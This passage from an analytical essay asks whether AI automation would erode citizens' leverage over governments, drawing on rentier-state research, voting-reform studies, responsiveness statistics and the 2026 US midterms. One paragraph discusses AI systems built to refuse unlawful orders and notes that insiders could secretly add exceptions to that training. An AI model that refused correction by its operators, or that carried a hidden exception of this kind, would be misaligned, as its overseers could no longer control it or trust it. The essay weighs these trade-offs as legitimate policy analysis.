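Dorrell also reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. Employees have little direct control over this money, because employers usually deduct it before paying them. These taxes protect employees indirectly, because a government that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work.

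A rough calculation from the American figure shows how far automation would have to go to remove that reason. It assumes that tax rates stay the same, that employment taxes rise and fall with the labour share, and that all other revenue rises and falls with the share of income going to owners. If the labour share fell from 60% to 45%, as in Anthropic's most extreme scenario for 2030, employment taxes would still provide about 53% of revenue. For them to provide only a quarter, the labour share would have to fall to about 20%. The government would then get about three quarters of its revenue from other sources, much as Saudi Arabia's gets about 75% from oil, according to Drago and Laine. Many occupations would probably lose the power to strike long before that.

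Sales taxes would not make the government depend on people again if the government also had to supply the money they spent. If it pays someone $20,000 a year in benefits and collects $3,000 back in sales tax, it still spends a net $17,000.

### Police and soldiers

According to Kulveit and colleagues, human soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They have families among the public, so the government cannot treat the public too badly, and they can refuse orders or carry them out slowly, as some did in Seoul in 2024. Machines have no families, and would refuse orders only if someone had built them to.

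Automation has gone furthest in surveillance. According to Boix, China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, many of which could record the features of passers-by as data. With better information, a government can pick out organisers instead of attacking whole crowds, which costs less and provokes less anger. The internet can also help a government's opponents, but Boix found little evidence that it had made movements against dictatorships more successful.

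Riot police and soldiers are much harder to replace. Armies now use drones in large numbers, but people still maintain them, supply them and decide where to send them. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes and wants it to begin operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military staff in the near term. For now, a government that wanted to control a large population by force would need many thousands of people to help.

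In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

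Even a strict treaty might do little to protect voters from their own government. The convention governing these talks covers armed conflict but not riots or similar disturbances. A treaty might also require only that a human approve each attack. A single loyal officer could do that, which would restrain a ruler much less than needing thousands of people to obey, as rulers have in the past.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If that is right, automating the police would remove less protection than the argument implies. But private guns are a poor measure of what rulers feared, since general strikes and mutinies don't require them. Von Knebel also points out that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside government, which would make rebels more dangerous. But terrorists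 would become more dangerous too, so few citizens would want to rely on this for protection.

### What oil money did to governments

Some states already get most of their income without their people's work, from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Researchers call them rentier states, and they differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

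Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but are not much reassured, because a ruler who buys off the public can later return to repression, and AI would make it easier to detect and defeat a revolt.

Two countries are too few to show what oil does in general. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, concluded that oil does not hold back democracy. They thought earlier researchers had mistaken other lasting differences between countries for effects of oil, so they followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. More resource income went with less democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

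Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil began to hold back democracy around 1980. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so they argued that most of the two centuries had no bearing on the question. They also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past, because those states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s while countries without oil changed much more. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries producing less than $100 of oil per person did so at more than twice the rate of the others. With a $500 threshold, the difference was fivefold.

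Andersen and Ross attribute this to governments starting to receive the oil money, though they say they cannot prove it. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. According to one study they cite, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

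The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Andersen and Ross dated the change to 1980, a rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points when they dated it to 1984. They think these averages, which include democracies, understate oil's effect on dictatorships.

In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied 131 countries between 1962 and 2009, looking at democracies and dictatorships separately. They identified each country's main export commodity, such as oil, coffee or copper, and treated a rise in its world price as a windfall. A single country's politics rarely affects the world price, so if windfalls and political changes are linked, the windfalls are likely to be the cause. They found that windfalls had no significant effect on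 democracies.

Dictatorships became harsher, especially the weaker ones. On a scale from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy, a 10% price rise eventually lowered the score of a country at −2 by 1.65 points and that of a country at −6 by 0.8 points. In Kazakhstan, for instance, the price of oil doubled in the three years before 2002. That year the president enacted a strict law on political parties, and the number of legal parties fell from 19 to eight. Caselli and Tesei reason that a windfall gives rulers more money to spend on staying in power and more to gain from doing so.

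Oil money therefore seems to have helped dictators without bringing down established democracies, but AI could bring a much larger change than any of these windfalls. The main export commodity was worth only about 7% of national output in the average country. Caselli and Tesei found no harm to democracies even when they left out the countries where the commodity mattered least, but every democracy they studied still needed its people to work, pay taxes and staff the army.

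### Who would receive the profits from AI

If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who receives the money from AI. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, much as foreign companies controlled the oil of most poorer countries before the 1970s. Most countries have no leading AI company. If foreign systems replaced their workers, their governments would lose wage taxes and gain no source of revenue comparable to oil. Both the governments and their citizens would be poor, which is a serious problem but a different one from the oil curse.

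Countries home to AI companies could tax them. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly on company taxes, which in 2022 made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They treat a large rise in that share as a sign that the curse is taking hold. But an AI company, unlike an oil field, can threaten to move abroad, and Dorrell warns that a government relying on such taxes might come to serve a narrower group of corporate interests. Automation would make governments less dependent on citizens whether or not they captured the profits, but rulers would have a freer hand if they did, because companies would otherwise have more power over them. This also complicates plans to pay everyone an income from AI profits, since the tax that funded the payments would reduce the state's dependence on the people receiving them.

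Norway is the most hopeful precedent. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, according to Drago and Laine, and it is still one of the world's most democratic countries. They call this a narrow path, because Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and an active press before it found oil. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

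Norway is a fair comparison in that many of the countries now adopting AI are also long-established democracies. But the cases differ because oil never did Norwegians' jobs. They went on working, providing most of the state's revenue and serving in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can manage enormous public wealth while it still needs its people, but not what would happen if it stopped needing them.

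### What could keep votes effective

Democracy has been very durable in rich countries. Of the 69 collapses of democracy that Boix reports between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, in 1996 dollars, and none were in countries above $10,000. Elections may be part of the reason, because politicians who fear losing them have to respond to hardship before it becomes dangerous. Boix adds that this works only if politicians answer to the public and not to a few rich interests.

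The record is limited because it ends in 2007, and until then every rich democracy had also needed its workers. High incomes may have protected democracy only because they came with greater equality, which automation could reverse. Boix considers this possibility but cites later research that found inequality does not destabilise democracies in highly developed countries. Researchers cannot test whether that would still hold if most people had no useful work. Von Knebel cites a study that found a democracy has only about a one in five chance of avoiding collapse once it begins to slide towards autocracy. Durable institutions may therefore be better at preventing a decline than at stopping one.

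Rich democracies have professional armies, and a few have nuclear weapons, that their citizens could not hope to defeat. Yet their governments spend much of their revenue on pensions, health care and schools rather than using force to rob the public. A government that can crush its citizens therefore won't necessarily do so. There are several reasons for this restraint, and automation would affect them differently. Turning the army on a city would wreck the economy that pays for the army, and the soldiers might refuse to do it. Automation could weaken both of these restraints. Politicians and officials may also believe in democracy, and automation would leave that belief in place, at least at first. But that belief has never been the only restraint, so nobody knows how well it would work alone.

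People may also keep some valuable work. Dorrell reports the economist Daniel Susskind's view that customers may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and that societies may feel obliged to keep people involved in medicine and politics. These jobs would provide income and dignity, but might not give workers much leverage. A teachers' strike, for example, disrupts the economy largely because parents have to stay at home instead of working, so it would be less disruptive if most parents had no jobs. Susskind also accepts that these preferences may change as AI improves.

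Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues advocate in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever controls them and willing to break the law for that person. If police and military systems followed the law, they would refuse a president's unlawful order to arrest members of parliament, as human soldiers might. The systems might even refuse more dependably than soldiers, since every copy would refuse and none would have a family that someone could threaten.

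This is still a proposal, and no constitutional crisis has tested it. A president who controlled parliament and the courts could make an order lawful before giving it. People with access to a system's training might remove the refusals or secretly add an exception for themselves. Safety researchers also want humans to be able to correct AI systems and shut them down, which is harder if a system may refuse its operators. Thousands of copies of one system could also all misjudge the law in the same way, whereas soldiers decide separately. A parliament that wanted this protection would have to require it by law and give independent inspectors the means to test for it, and do both while it could still count on human soldiers and officials to enforce its decision.

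## Testing whether voters with little economic power get what they vote for

Every democracy has voters who get little power from their work. Pensioners and unemployed people cannot strike, and a farmhand in a region full of job seekers is easy to replace. If governments respond to these groups anyway, voting itself must give them some power. How governments treat them is the nearest existing test of how people would fare as voters if AI took over their jobs.

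The most informative cases are those where a group gained an effective vote while its work became no more valuable. Comparing poor voters with rich ones doesn't reveal much, because the two groups differ in many ways besides economic power.

### What governments did for new voters

Brazil had universal suffrage in the 1990s, but many poor people's votes did not count. About 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note, and the paper ballot required voters to write down a candidate's name or five-digit number. In 1998, the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. The electoral authority then introduced a voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's. It displayed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned voters who typed a number that didn't exist.

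In 1998 there were too few voting machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) measured the machines' effects by comparing municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. The machines cut blank and invalid votes by more than a tenth of total turnout, and by more where more people were illiterate.

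Fujiwara then looked at health care, because poorer Brazilians rely mostly on the public system. In states where most people lived in large municipalities, voting machines had most of their effect in 1998. In the other states, they had it in 2002, when everyone used them. Health spending grew faster in the first group after 1998 and in the second group after 2002. Few other causes would shift from one group to the other at exactly that point. Fujiwara estimates that giving about a tenth of voters an effective vote raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share who made more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies with low birth weight fell by half a point. Neither measure changed among more educated mothers.

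*Free or fair elections?*, another study of the machines' introduction, found that they also made it harder to add false votes during the count, but more tempting to vote twice. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a more honest count, which would still be an effect of votes rather than bargaining power.

Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from registering to vote. Fewer than 8% of black adults in Mississippi were registered just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests there. By 1967, more than 50% were registered in every southern state. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines how the ban affected state funding for local governments, most of which went to schools. It compares seven states that had used the tests with four southern states that had not. In the decade and a half after the ban, funding per person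 rose 12.4% more in the average county of the seven states than in a county with the same share of black residents in the other four. A 1% rise in turnout went with a rise of roughly 1% in funding.

The published version of *Valuing the Vote* (2014) covers 20 years and combines three comparisons: before and after the act, states with and without the tests, and counties with more and fewer black residents. These comparisons cannot show whether the money reached black or white children within a county. The big increase in black officeholders came about two decades after the act, so the politicians who moved the money were mostly white people who now needed black votes. Many of the new voters were also losing bargaining power at the time, because machines went from picking a small part of the American cotton crop in 1950 to picking nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s.

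American women are a third case. Fewer than one in ten married women had a paid job in 1920, the year the Constitution guaranteed women the vote. Several states had let women vote earlier. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) found that legislators changed how they voted immediately after such laws passed. Local spending on public health rose sharply and paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

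None of these reforms made anyone's labour more valuable, so the votes probably caused the new spending. But politicians find this kind of spending easy to grant. Cascio and Washington point out that a politician can build roads and schools for several groups at once, whereas voting on a law means taking a side and disappointing someone. A rule against replacing call-centre staff with a bot is much more like such a law, since employers would fight it.

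Some of women's early gains were also later reversed (Morgan-Collins 2018). For example, Congress began funding care for mothers and infants in 1921 but let the programme lapse in 1929. In *Votes Without Leverage* (1998), the political scientist Anna Harvey attributed such losses to the weakness of women's organisations in elections. Harvey used "leverage" to mean the ability to swing an election, not to withhold work. Politicians at first feared that women would vote as a bloc, but they lost interest when no organisation emerged that could deliver or withhold those votes.

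### Pensioners and the unemployed

Pensioners do have such organisations. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell traced how Social Security, the American public pension, turned older people from the least politically active age group into the most active. The pension gave them income, free time and a reason to follow Congress, and it gave interest groups members to recruit. Richer people usually take part in politics more than poorer people, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to contact officials about it.

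Politicians have learned to be careful with retirees. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed an abrupt cut in pensions for people who retired early. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against it. In 1983 Congress did cut future pensions by raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but the change began to take effect only in 2000 and did not affect anyone who had already retired.

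Unemployed people rarely inspire that kind of caution, partly because fewer of them vote. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over said they had voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Surveys also regularly find that unemployed people vote less than people with jobs, but this does not prove that losing a job stops anyone voting. In *Injury to Insult* (1979), Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba concluded that unemployed Americans took less part in politics mainly because they already had less education and lower incomes. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that high unemployment raised turnout in the electorate as a whole. Mass displacement might therefore bring more people to the polls, including many who still had jobs but feared losing them.

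Long-term unemployment may weaken political organisation more than it weakens voting. The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, about an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. People had far more time to read and take part in politics but did less of both. Loans from the workers' library fell by almost half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them, and subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by about 60%. This was only one village, in a severe depression, and its people were very poor. A country that paid displaced workers a decent income might avoid much of this apathy.

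Poor people may also vote less because they expect less from it. *Political inequality* (2023), a working paper from the World Inequality Database, gives this as the reason for the growing gap in turnout between rich and poor, and questions the usual explanation that voting takes too much time or effort for the poor. Practical obstacles clearly did matter in Brazil. If low expectations are now the larger problem, making voting easier will not be enough, and governments that ignore displaced workers could discourage them from voting and then lose fewer votes by ignoring them.

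Pensioners' numbers help them a great deal politically. The United States had about 61 million people aged 65 or over in 2024 and about 7 million unemployed. People also stay pensioners for the long term, whereas most unemployed people soon find work and stop thinking of themselves as unemployed. Many older people own their homes and have savings, which makes it easier for them to join organisations and give money to campaigns.

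Pensioners can also say that they earned their benefits. Franklin Roosevelt defended payroll contributions by saying they gave workers "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. Having contributed helps protect a benefit, but it doesn't make it safe. German workers also pay into unemployment insurance, but in 2006 their government cut the longest period for which older workers could draw it from 32 months to 18. Two years later, after a political backlash, it raised the limit to 24 months, but only for people aged 58 and over.

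A cut in pensions worries a large part of the working population, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and many people have parents they would have to support without a pension. Far fewer workers expect to be unemployed for years. That could change if automation spread across most occupations, and people with jobs might then defend benefits for displaced workers as they now defend pensions. But other voters might not support each group of displaced workers if automation reached one occupation at a time.

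### Who wins when rich and poor disagree

Pensioners and new voters are special cases, so researchers have also looked for a general pattern across hundreds of decisions. In the best-known study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American national policy between 1981 and 2002. They estimated what share of people supported each change at the median income and at the 90th percentile, where income is higher than that of 90% of the population. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

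Policy changes that middle-income people liked were more likely to happen, but so were changes that affluent people liked. To separate the two effects, Gilens and Page put both groups' opinions and the positions of interest groups into one statistical model. The estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while that of affluent opinion fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. If that is right, ordinary Americans get what they want mainly when richer people want it too, and the influence test fails.

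The trouble is that the two groups nearly always want similar things. If two friends like the same films, watching what they go to see won't reveal who chose. Statisticians measure such agreement by the correlation r, which is 1 when two sets of opinions move together perfectly. In a model with two correlated measures, the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, by

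1/(1 − r²).

The raw correlation between middle-income and affluent opinion is 0.94. With a correlation that high, researchers would need about 8.6 times as many questions to be as sure of each group's separate effect as they would if the opinions were unrelated. Gilens and Page believed that part of the correlation came from survey errors, and their correction lowered it to 0.78. Researchers would then need about 2.6 times as many questions.

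Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data in which the right answer was known. When middle-income opinion had a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of affluent opinion, the method estimated it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens replied in 2016 that this criticism was misplaced. Bashir also noted that the views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups together explained less than a tenth of the variation in what the government did.

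A simpler test is to count wins. Bashir found 185 questions on which most middle-income people were on one side and most affluent people on the other. The middle-income side got its way 47% of the time. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich almost always win, but it is limited evidence of middle-income influence, because deciding each question by coin toss would have given that side about half the wins. The middle-income side also defended existing policy more often, which should have helped it, since about two thirds of all the proposed changes failed.

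In May 2026, Enns identified a problem with another of Gilens's methods (*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*). To get around the high correlation, Gilens had looked only at proposals for which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This mixes proposals that the rich like more with proposals that the poor like more. Those the rich like more pass more often, for whatever reason, and tend to have less support among the poor. Mixing the two kinds can therefore hide the effect of poor people's support, as this invented example shows.

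| Poor people in favour | Chance of passing if the rich like it more | Chance of passing if the poor like it more | Average for both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | no such proposals | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | no such proposals | 40% | 40% |

In each of the middle columns, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. In the last column, which assumes equal numbers of both kinds of proposal at 50%, their support appears to make no difference. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns allowed for the two kinds of proposal, the estimated effect of opinion at the 10th percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the effect at the 90th fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

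The data show that policy follows public opinion as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business groups and other organised interests, but they do not show which income group's opinions influence it. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the corrected method still gave the poor an effect of 0.31, because their opinions were so similar to those of the affluent. These figures are therefore not evidence that the government responds to poor people.

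In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are still more likely to pass. Enns doubted that this always helps the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A better chance of passing hardly helps the affluent when 83% of them don't support the cut. Someone else, such as an industry or a few billionaires, may want these proposals to pass.

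Enns and Gelman agree that the data cannot measure the power of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. People who own large shares of AI companies are far richer, and they might have great influence even if teachers and cleaners had the same influence as each other.

Enns cites Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), who used actual votes instead of surveys. They compared how California's legislators voted on 77 issues with how people in the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and found that the poorer neighbourhoods were represented no worse than the richer ones. The party in power may also matter. The political scientist Agustin Markarian told Matt Grossmann in an interview, *Which groups win policy under each party?*, that white Americans get what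 they want more often under Republicans, and not only because most of them are Republicans.

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* covers about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries over nearly 40 years. Governments were more likely to carry out policies that the rich supported than policies that the poor supported. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council finds a far larger gap for welfare spending, with middle-income people having about 7% of the influence of those at the top. That figure depends on an estimate that governments moved against poor people's wishes almost as strongly as they moved towards rich people's. Governments may do this, but such an estimate can also arise by accident when rich and poor people's opinions are highly correlated, so the 7% figure is not reliable.

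The most recent systematic review, Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together, these suggest that policy reflects rich people's preferences better than poorer people's. But the gap was much wider in models that included several income groups at once, as Gilens and Page's did, than in models that took one group at a time. The gap was also wider in other rich democracies than in the United States, which is odd if private campaign money is the main cause. It was no larger for economic policy, where the rich have most at stake. Elkjær and Klitgaard think the cause is more general. One possibility is that politicians respond to people who vote, and poor people vote less. Another is that surveys measure poor people's opinions less accurately, which would make their influence look smaller than it is.

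A modest advantage for people with higher incomes fits this evidence better than either equal influence or rule by the rich alone. If so, poorer voters partly pass the influence test. A modest advantage is also easier to reconcile with the fact that politicians in Brazil and the American South spent more on new voters, which they would have had no reason to do if poor people's opinions had no influence.

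### What displaced workers could expect

Agreement between rich and poor has protected poorer voters whether or not politicians listened to them. Gilens has called this a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy", but the benefits, such as a new hospital, are still real. Transformative AI could reduce this agreement. Most affluent people today live on salaries, as middle-income people do, and both groups want jobs, decent schools and reliable health care. If income came mainly from owning companies, owners and displaced workers would disagree more often about taxes, benefits and which jobs AI may do. Displaced workers would then have to rely on their own influence, which nobody has measured well.

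Workers displaced by AI would probably at first resemble the unemployed more than pensioners, because they would be scattered across occupations and unsure how long they would be out of work. If the displacement lasted, they could become numerous enough to win elections and might form organisations as pensioners did. But a group that took a decade to organise might pass the influence test and still fail on reach, because its laws would come too late.

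Even the pensioners' success depends on other people's work. About 2.7 American workers pay into Social Security for every person who draws a benefit, and many of those workers support the system because they expect to use it. The women who gained the vote in 1920 mostly lived in households with a wage earner, and they did the unpaid work of raising the next generation of workers. Poor Brazilians and black southerners were part of the labour force. In each case, the government depended on a majority who worked, which gave everyone's votes some protection. If most people lived on benefits, their votes would lack that protection.

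## Tracing public opinion on AI into policy

Workers who could no longer strike would need politicians to act on their views before their jobs disappeared. Public opinion on AI is now clear enough to see how much of it parties and legislatures take up. The evidence is best for the United States, where pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026 and voters elected a new Congress in November.

### What voters want and how much they care

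In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, asked 6,594 people how fast AI was moving. 57% said "It's moving too fast", 26% thought the pace was right, and 2% thought it was too slow. Yet when the firm asked whether they were "optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of Artificial Intelligence", 44% said optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The question about pace doesn't distinguish between developers releasing better systems and employers using them, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on deployment.

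Opinion on jobs is more pessimistic. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 70% of Americans thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Gizmodo reported a survey in which nearly four in five respondents said they worried about the government "not having a plan" for workers who lose their jobs to AI. That wording invites agreement, since few people would say the lack of a plan doesn't worry them.

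Survey questions about regulation are more informative when they mention a drawback. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead over China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used voter files to check who had voted in the 2024 elections, and found that voters favoured regulation more than non-voters did. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be "very positive", 43% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate it.

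However, politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues, and polls differ on how much AI matters to voters. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters call it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But people can call any number of issues important when pollsters ask about each one separately. In the survey that Gizmodo reported, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other in a year.

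### What members of parliament propose

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI terms in many languages and found 19,411 candidates, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model's selections matched a human coder's about 98% of the time. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model.

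Only about one speech in 285 dealt with AI and work, but that share rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. It grew because AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

In the 5,317 speeches, 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed were about adopting AI and investing in it. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours, 2.3%. More than a third of the proposed regulation concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media, which have little to do with most people's jobs. Safeguards against losing work to AI made up 27.2% of the regulation, or about 6% of all proposed responses. Human oversight, platform work and management by algorithm made up 13.0%, or about 3% of all responses. Few speakers therefore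 spoke up for workers like the staff at Co-op Legal Services, whose calls are scored by AI.

Parties talked about AI and work about equally often, but they described it very differently.

| Party family | How its speakers described AI's effect on work | What they mostly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches, an opportunity in fewer than a third | Regulation and restriction |
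| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and adoption about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Adoption and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and the radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Adoption and investment |

The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. These workers may support such a party because of immigration and so help elect politicians who promote AI. Social democratic parties, which historically represented organised labour, also lean towards adopting AI.

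Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and promote its adoption, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Opposition parties put more emphasis on threats and regulation. The difference may arise because governments have to answer for economic growth and public services. The study can't show that taking office changes a party's position, but it gives voters some reason to doubt that a party critical of AI in opposition will stay critical in government.

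In the United States, speakers strongly tended to call AI an opportunity, while most of the public thought it was moving too fast. Chueri and Törnberg stop short of calling this a failure of representation, because their study and the studies of opinion cover different people, countries and periods. A speaker may also want both investment and regulation. Compensation may be rare because most rich countries already pay unemployment benefits whatever the cause of a job loss, and because few people have yet visibly lost work to AI.

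Speeches show which proposals politicians think are worth making in public. A voter who wanted compensation for displaced workers, or a say over AI at work, would have heard very little about either. But speeches don't record what parties traded in private, what lobbyists obtained or how members voted.

### The part AI played in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins in November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most of these opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans because other issues or party loyalty mattered more to them.

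*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. More people named government corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

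Winners can still treat the result as a mandate. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, argued that voters had backed rules for AI and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim also thought strong legislation had become much more likely. But President Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats would probably have at most 56 senators and 261 representatives, so even after a historic landslide they would need the president's agreement or many Republican votes.

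### What the campaign money achieved

Two networks of super PACs fought over how to regulate AI. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

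*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which used a different tracker, gave a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from groups that favour stronger safeguards or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Some of the money for this second set of groups also came from people at AI companies.

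The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either network.

After that, the industry largely avoided close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina, the Republican candidate for the Senate, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", lost even though two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting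 her.

Groups that campaigned against the industry did better. Tomorrow Together, which supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. Guardrails Alliance, a similar group, targeted five candidates, all of whom lost. But most Republicans backed by either of the two big networks lost too, so the swing to the Democrats probably explains much of this record. Election results also can't show whether some candidates kept quiet about AI because they feared attack advertisements. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and still had more than $20 million after the election, enough to worry a candidate in a cheap race.

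### Why voters can block a building

Voters had much more direct power over data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in 10 states, and all but one went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The same article reports 21 measures in Ohio, where four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power and others banned them altogether. A Wisconsin measure will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes, including one in New Jersey, were only advisory.

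These restrictions passed comfortably. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) counts 13 states instead of 10 and quotes a campaigner who listed several Ohio towns where the restrictions passed with around 70% or more of the vote. Some votes stopped a planned project, and others ruled out projects before anyone had proposed them. Where a measure was binding, residents passed the tests of influence and refusal, and they decided before construction, when complying cost little.

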